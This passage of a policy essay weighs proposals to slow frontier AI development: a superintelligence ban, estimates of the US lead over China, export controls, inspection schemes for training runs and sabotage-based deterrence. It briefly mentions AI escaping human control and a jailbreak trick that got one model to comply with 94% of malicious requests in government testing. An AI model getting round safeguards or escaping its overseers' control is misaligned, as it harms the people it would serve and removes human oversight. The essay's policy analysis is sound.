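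Mowshowitz supports most of what Amodei wants but worries that it would have too little effect. The major developers already test their models before release, and he sees little value in requiring tests unless a bad result has consequences. He also thinks a company could technically comply with a rule on risk reports while revealing very little, and names xAI and Meta as developers that might. Embedded evaluators would make this harder, because they could compare the report with what they had seen. They would still depend on an agency willing to act on their findings, perhaps by halting a training run that had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

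### Banning superintelligence

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough. They have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had called for a ban that would end once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

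The case for a ban rests on doubt that anyone will learn to control a superintelligent AI in time. If each company slows by a year and control methods still do not exist, the slowdown only delays the disaster by a year. A ban would also stop companies from deciding for everyone how much risk is acceptable. Some of its supporters would object even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence, because it could leave people with little say over their own future.

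Amodei rejects a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him to separate these reasons. If the fear of authoritarian states is decisive, Amodei should support a halt that included China. If he would oppose even that, something other than hostile states keeps him from supporting a ban, and he would need a much better case that companies can build superintelligence safely.

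OpenAI's position is closer to a permanent ban than it first appears, because OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and so accepts that it might never build it. The main difference is that the permanent ban would require a new law to lift, however strong the evidence of safety, whereas OpenAI would let developers continue once they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI hasn't settled who would judge the demonstration.

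A ban would face the same difficulties of measurement and inspection as a pacing rule. Congress would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, in terms that a court could apply, and a definition based on perplexity would have the faults that Kaplan found. Inspectors would also have to detect secret training runs. A ban could use a wider safety margin than a pacing rule, since it would not need to let companies go right up to the limit. The wider margin would make cheating easier to spot, but companies would have to give up a larger number of useful models that were probably safe.

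## Whether caution would hand the lead to hostile states

None of the American plans to slow down binds China. If American developers slow down to prevent a disaster and Chinese developers do not, a lead of a few months could disappear, and the Chinese government could be the first to control AI powerful enough to dominate other countries.

### The case for staying ahead

Donald Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

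In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that powerful AI could design better drones, speed up their manufacture and coordinate millions of them, perhaps well enough to beat any army. In his view, only a country with comparable AI could defend itself, and he likens a war between a country with such AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, because AI might help find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also fears that recursive self-improvement would let whoever is ahead keep extending their lead.

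Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that a government can put a new AI ability to military use within weeks. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure through flaws no one else knew about yet.

The paper also argues that a Chinese lead would make accidents more likely. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. So if American developers lose the lead because of caution, the most powerful models may come from companies that take less care.

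The risk of losing the lead to a hostile state is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against a delay of weeks. It applies only to China, because Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on other countries' models. Slower frontier development would leave those three with less capable models to misuse.

### How Amodei's view changed

Amodei told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he still held that view in January 2026. In its May paper, Anthropic said it wanted to widen the lead over China to 12 to 24 months by 2028.

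By September he wanted to use some of the lead to slow down. Bauschard (2026) summarises this new position in *The Race to What?*: developers in democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China overtakes them.

Amodei had become more worried about accidents but no less worried about China, writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". In the same essay, he asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes. The slowdown and the export controls depend on each other, because a bigger lead over China leaves more room to slow down.

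### How big the lead is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American models on sale. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and said the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI may have a political agenda, and that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding fairly steady.

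CAISI used nine tests and gave models more credit for solving harder problems. Two of the tests are private, and the Russian-language site Takoe Kino reports that these two showed the largest gaps. On a private hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. On a public test of advanced science, DeepSeek scored 90%, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Critics called the method convenient, since nobody outside CAISI can repeat the private tests. But keeping tests private also prevents developers from training their models on the questions. The difference between DeepSeek's results could mean that its public scores overstate its ability, or that it is weaker at hacking than at science.

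Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller and shrinking gap. It put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The comparison included GLM-5.2, which came out after CAISI's report.

In June David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told Fox Business that America was "only six to nine months ahead" (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He has also said that GLM-5.2 matched the American models then on public sale. These remarks give quite different impressions of the lead, but they could both be true if the American companies' unreleased models were several months ahead. Sacks opposes heavy regulation, and a small lead helps his case.

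Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

| Who made the estimate | Date in 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|---|
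| Epoch AI | January | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| CAISI | May | about 8 months |
| David Sacks | June | 6 to 9 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | July | 4 to 7 months over open-weight models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | 6% in performance |
| China Daily | October | around 3% in performance |

Percentage gaps in test scores do not show how many months one model is behind another. If most questions on a test are easy, two models can score within 3% of each other even though the weaker one is a year away from solving the hard ones. Rankings also shift quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but it had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

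### What a lead of months would buy

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei skips several steps between a better model and military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews. China could have the weaker model and still put AI into more factories and vehicles than the United States does. He would ask what a lead lets one side do, whether the other side can counter it, and whether the lead will last beyond the next model release.

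Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that the winner takes everything. In 2025, the most popular model in the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, were Chinese. This is good evidence that no company has a lasting hold on the market. But customers often choose a model for its price, so the figures are poor evidence about military competition.

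How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what the AI is used for. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful the day it is ready. New drones take far longer to build and deploy, so a rival has more time to catch up. The lead would matter most under recursive self-improvement.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese government. If nobody knows how to control the most powerful models, a government that gets one first may cause an accident rather than gain a weapon. That would still be a reason to stop China from building such a model, but not a reason for its rivals to build one sooner.

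### What export controls restrict

America's lead depends partly on chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The department tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. In December 2024 it extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need.

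In January 2026, the Trump administration loosened its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. It still barred sales of the newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. Controls on the most advanced chips were still in force in September, when Amodei asked the government to keep them.

Chinese developers can get round the controls in two main ways, by buying smuggled chips or by renting chips abroad. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

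There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as a main constraint, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that puts 74% of the world's computing power in the United States.

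The size of the lead this gives America is less clear. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, and that this puts it one to two years ahead. The measured gap is mostly shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in some other way.

Anthropic credits Chinese companies' talent but gives most weight to smuggled and rented chips and to distillation. Analysts cited by Kumari point to efficiency. By one measure, Chinese models could handle about 75% of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American models, which were still better at the hardest tasks. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, also plays down the possibility that export controls will push China to build a stronger chip industry of its own.

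Even if tighter controls work, they widen the lead slowly. Chips already in China keep working, and a developer halfway through training a model can usually finish it. The controls therefore do more to make a slowdown feasible in 2028 than now.

### When a delay protects the lead

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model behind it. Suppose American developers are L months ahead of China, and with probability t China steals their newest model and wipes out the lead. The expected lead is (1 − t)L. If the developers spend k months on security and cut the probability of theft to t′, the expected lead becomes (1 − t′)(L − k).

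If developers lead hostile states by nine months and face a 30% chance of a theft that erases the lead (both figures are invented), their expected lead is 0.7 × 9, or 6.3 months. A delay of a month and a half shortens the lead to 7.5 months, but if it also cuts the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead rises to 0.9 × 7.5, or 6.75 months. A delay of that length increases the expected lead only if it brings the chance of theft below 16%.

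The longest worthwhile delay is L(t − t′)/(1 − t′), which is two months in this example. If the lead were four months instead of nine, it would be about 27 days. A smaller lead leaves less time to protect it, which is a good reason to do the work early.

The result changes if several developers have equally good models, because China needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 30% chance of theft. The chance that all three avoid theft is only 34%, and the expected lead is 3.1 months. If all three delay by a month and a half and cut their risk to 10%, the expected lead rises to 5.5 months. If only one developer does this, the expected lead rises to four months, and that developer falls behind the other two. A common security rule would benefit the country much more than one company's caution, and it would be fairer to that company.

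The calculation ignores that developers can improve some of their security without delay. It also ignores that a stolen model goes out of date, so a theft may erase only part of the victim's lead, or may happen again. The formula values every month of lead equally, whereas a government might care mainly about not losing the lead altogether. In the first example, the delay raises the chance of keeping some lead from 70% to 90%, and a cautious government might accept it even if the average lead fell slightly. The formula also omits accidents, and including them would usually strengthen the case for delay.

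Nobody knows the real chance of theft, or how much six weeks of security work would reduce it. The example does show that if "every month counts", as Sacks put it, a lead is worth protecting as well as extending.

### Slowing within the lead

If developers in democracies slow down by less than their lead, they should still be ahead at the end. But they don't know exactly how far ahead they are. Estimates range from four to nine months, so a six-month slowdown could leave them anywhere from three months ahead to two months behind. A careful government would plan around the low estimate and check the gap often.

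They can also use the lead only once, because regaining the lost months would require moving faster than China again. Amodei proposes enlarging the lead first. According to Kumari, he believes chip controls, better security and action against distillation could widen it over the next three to five years. But he also thinks dangerous abilities may arrive within a year, so most of the added lead might come too late.

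A large lead could also be dangerous. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic, by contrast, expects China to be more willing to discuss safety when America is well ahead. Both are guesses about how a few people in Beijing would react. A lead that looks temporary and defensive is probably less provocative than one that American officials describe as a means of domination.

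### Whether the United States could slow down alone

Some writers think the United States could slow the whole field by itself. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that there would also be less to steal. *America First* makes the argument at more length, but describes it as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each Chinese release depends on American models.

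If American developers slow down, how long they keep their lead depends on how much of China's progress relies on theirs. Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed, America is nine months ahead, and American developers halve their speed. If none of China's progress depends on America's, China catches up in 18 months. If half of it does, Chinese developers slow by a quarter and take three years to catch up.

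It is hard for companies to argue both that Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation and that a slowdown would give up much of America's lead. Anthropic argues that distillation is one of the main things keeping Chinese developers close. If so, America would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than Anthropic's warnings suggest. If Chinese developers would do nearly as well without distillation, a slowdown is riskier, and stopping distillation would achieve less.

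*America First* acknowledges that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American ones now use, so they would keep advancing. They would also have more reason to do original research if copying were no longer worthwhile. But they can copy only what they can access, as Anthropic's experience with the restricted Mythos models suggests. American developers could therefore release models later while continuing some research internally. This would preserve more of their lead than a full slowdown would, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents during internal tests.

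### An agreement with China

According to Kumari, Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would have countries test models for the most serious risks, set up a global standards body, or limit how fast AI may improve itself. A broad limit on the pace of AI would be hardest, because a country that cheated could gain so much. Amodei would accept an agreement only if inspectors could verify it well, or if cheating would not give a country a decisive military advantage.

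China and the United States have already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024. Neither country can check that the other complies, but this kind of agreement is the easiest to reach because neither would gain much by cheating.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a far more ambitious coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while leaving today's safe uses alone. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

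Inspectors would start with hardware, which is harder to hide than software. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and satellites can see its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore suggests limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Such a limit would be fairly easy to check, but it would also preserve America's large advantage in computing power, so China would have little reason to sign without getting something in return.

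Limits on training need closer inspection, because a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would repeat short stretches of it to check that the results matched the snapshots. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer used 5% of its chips for a secret training run, a random sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them.

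Inspecting a sample of chips won't reveal secret ones that are missing from the inspectors' list. Smuggling makes this worse, since nobody has a full record of the chips already in China. Inspectors could look for unexplained electricity use and protect engineers who report violations, but they might still miss a small hidden site. Such sites would undermine a ban on very large training runs less than a limit on AI-assisted research, because that research can take far fewer chips.

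Inspection also has to work without giving away secrets. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre, or an American one in China, would be well placed to steal them. Repeating the data centre's calculations on a sealed machine that both sides had examined would reduce the risk, but somebody would have to build one that both sides trust.

Advocates often compare such a deal to nuclear arms control, as Fortune (2026) notes. The comparison is most helpful for chips and data centres, which inspectors can count much as they once counted missiles. It fails for finished models, because a country that promised to delete one could keep a copy on a portable drive.

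### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose relying on threats instead of trust. If a country seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no country would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

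To make it more stable, they want governments to state clearly what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The plan has the advantage of needing no treaty or inspectors. But three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon criticised the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, based on reports from spies who may be wrong. A government might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for domination and attack it, or miss a real bid.

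It is also unclear whether sabotage would work for long. Developers keep copies of their weights and spread their work over many sites. A cyberattack might delay them by weeks, and a bombing campaign against a nuclear power could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent. The plan also conflicts with good security. If a developer protected its weights and networks well enough to keep out Chinese spies, China would find it harder to see what the developer was doing and to stop it. China might then fear the worst, or resort to bombing sooner.

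Deterrence of this kind is better treated as a risk to manage than as a substitute for an agreement. Governments that fear a rival's breakthrough may consider sabotage even if no one recommends it. If governments signaled more clearly what they are building, a mistake would be less likely.

### China's reaction

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as an attack on China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to work together. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

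The Global Times's objection to the essay's contents has some merit. Under the essay's proposal, China would join an agreement to slow down, and Washington would keep chips from China in the meantime, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that America wants a pause while it is ahead. But the newspaper did not offer a safer plan, and calling the essay a plot does not answer its argument about accidents, which would threaten China as well.

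Chinese leaders have also warned about AI's dangers. The Korea Times reports that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published one accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries. Xi has called for a framework for AI governance among developing countries, and presents China as a leader in open models. His proposals would give China more influence over the rules, just as American proposals favour the United States, and neither government has offered to slow its own developers first.

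### Who decides which states are hostile

China's government has long objected to how American officials classify countries. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it opposed dividing countries by ideology and overextending the concept of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*.

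The dispute matters because each side judges the other by what it might do with AI. In January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic provides AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". OpenAI and Anthropic also told the American government first about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. An official in Beijing could see this as giving a rival government early access to tools for breaking into other countries' systems, which is the same thing Americans fear from China.

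*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When one country arms itself for defence, others see a threat and arm themselves too, and all can end up less safe. The essay argues that by treating China as an enemy, Amodei helps create the danger he wants to avoid.

That objection explains how a race can keep itself going, but it does not show that the original fears were baseless. China's security services monitor religious minorities with AI, and hackers linked to the Chinese state use AI agents. Citizens of democracies can also use courts, elections and newspapers to resist abuses by their own governments. But Amodei does not treat those protections as enough. He lists democracies and AI companies as well as China among the actors to worry about, and he wants a firm ban on mass surveillance and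 propaganda at home.

"Hostile" is therefore one side's judgement, supported by evidence. A developer deciding who may open an account has to make such judgements, and can reasonably treat a military hacking unit differently from a hospital. Governments cannot base an agreement on that label, because no government will sign a document that calls it the enemy. The agreement would have to name conduct that both sides, including the United States, would give up, such as releasing self-spreading programs or attacking each other's hospitals.
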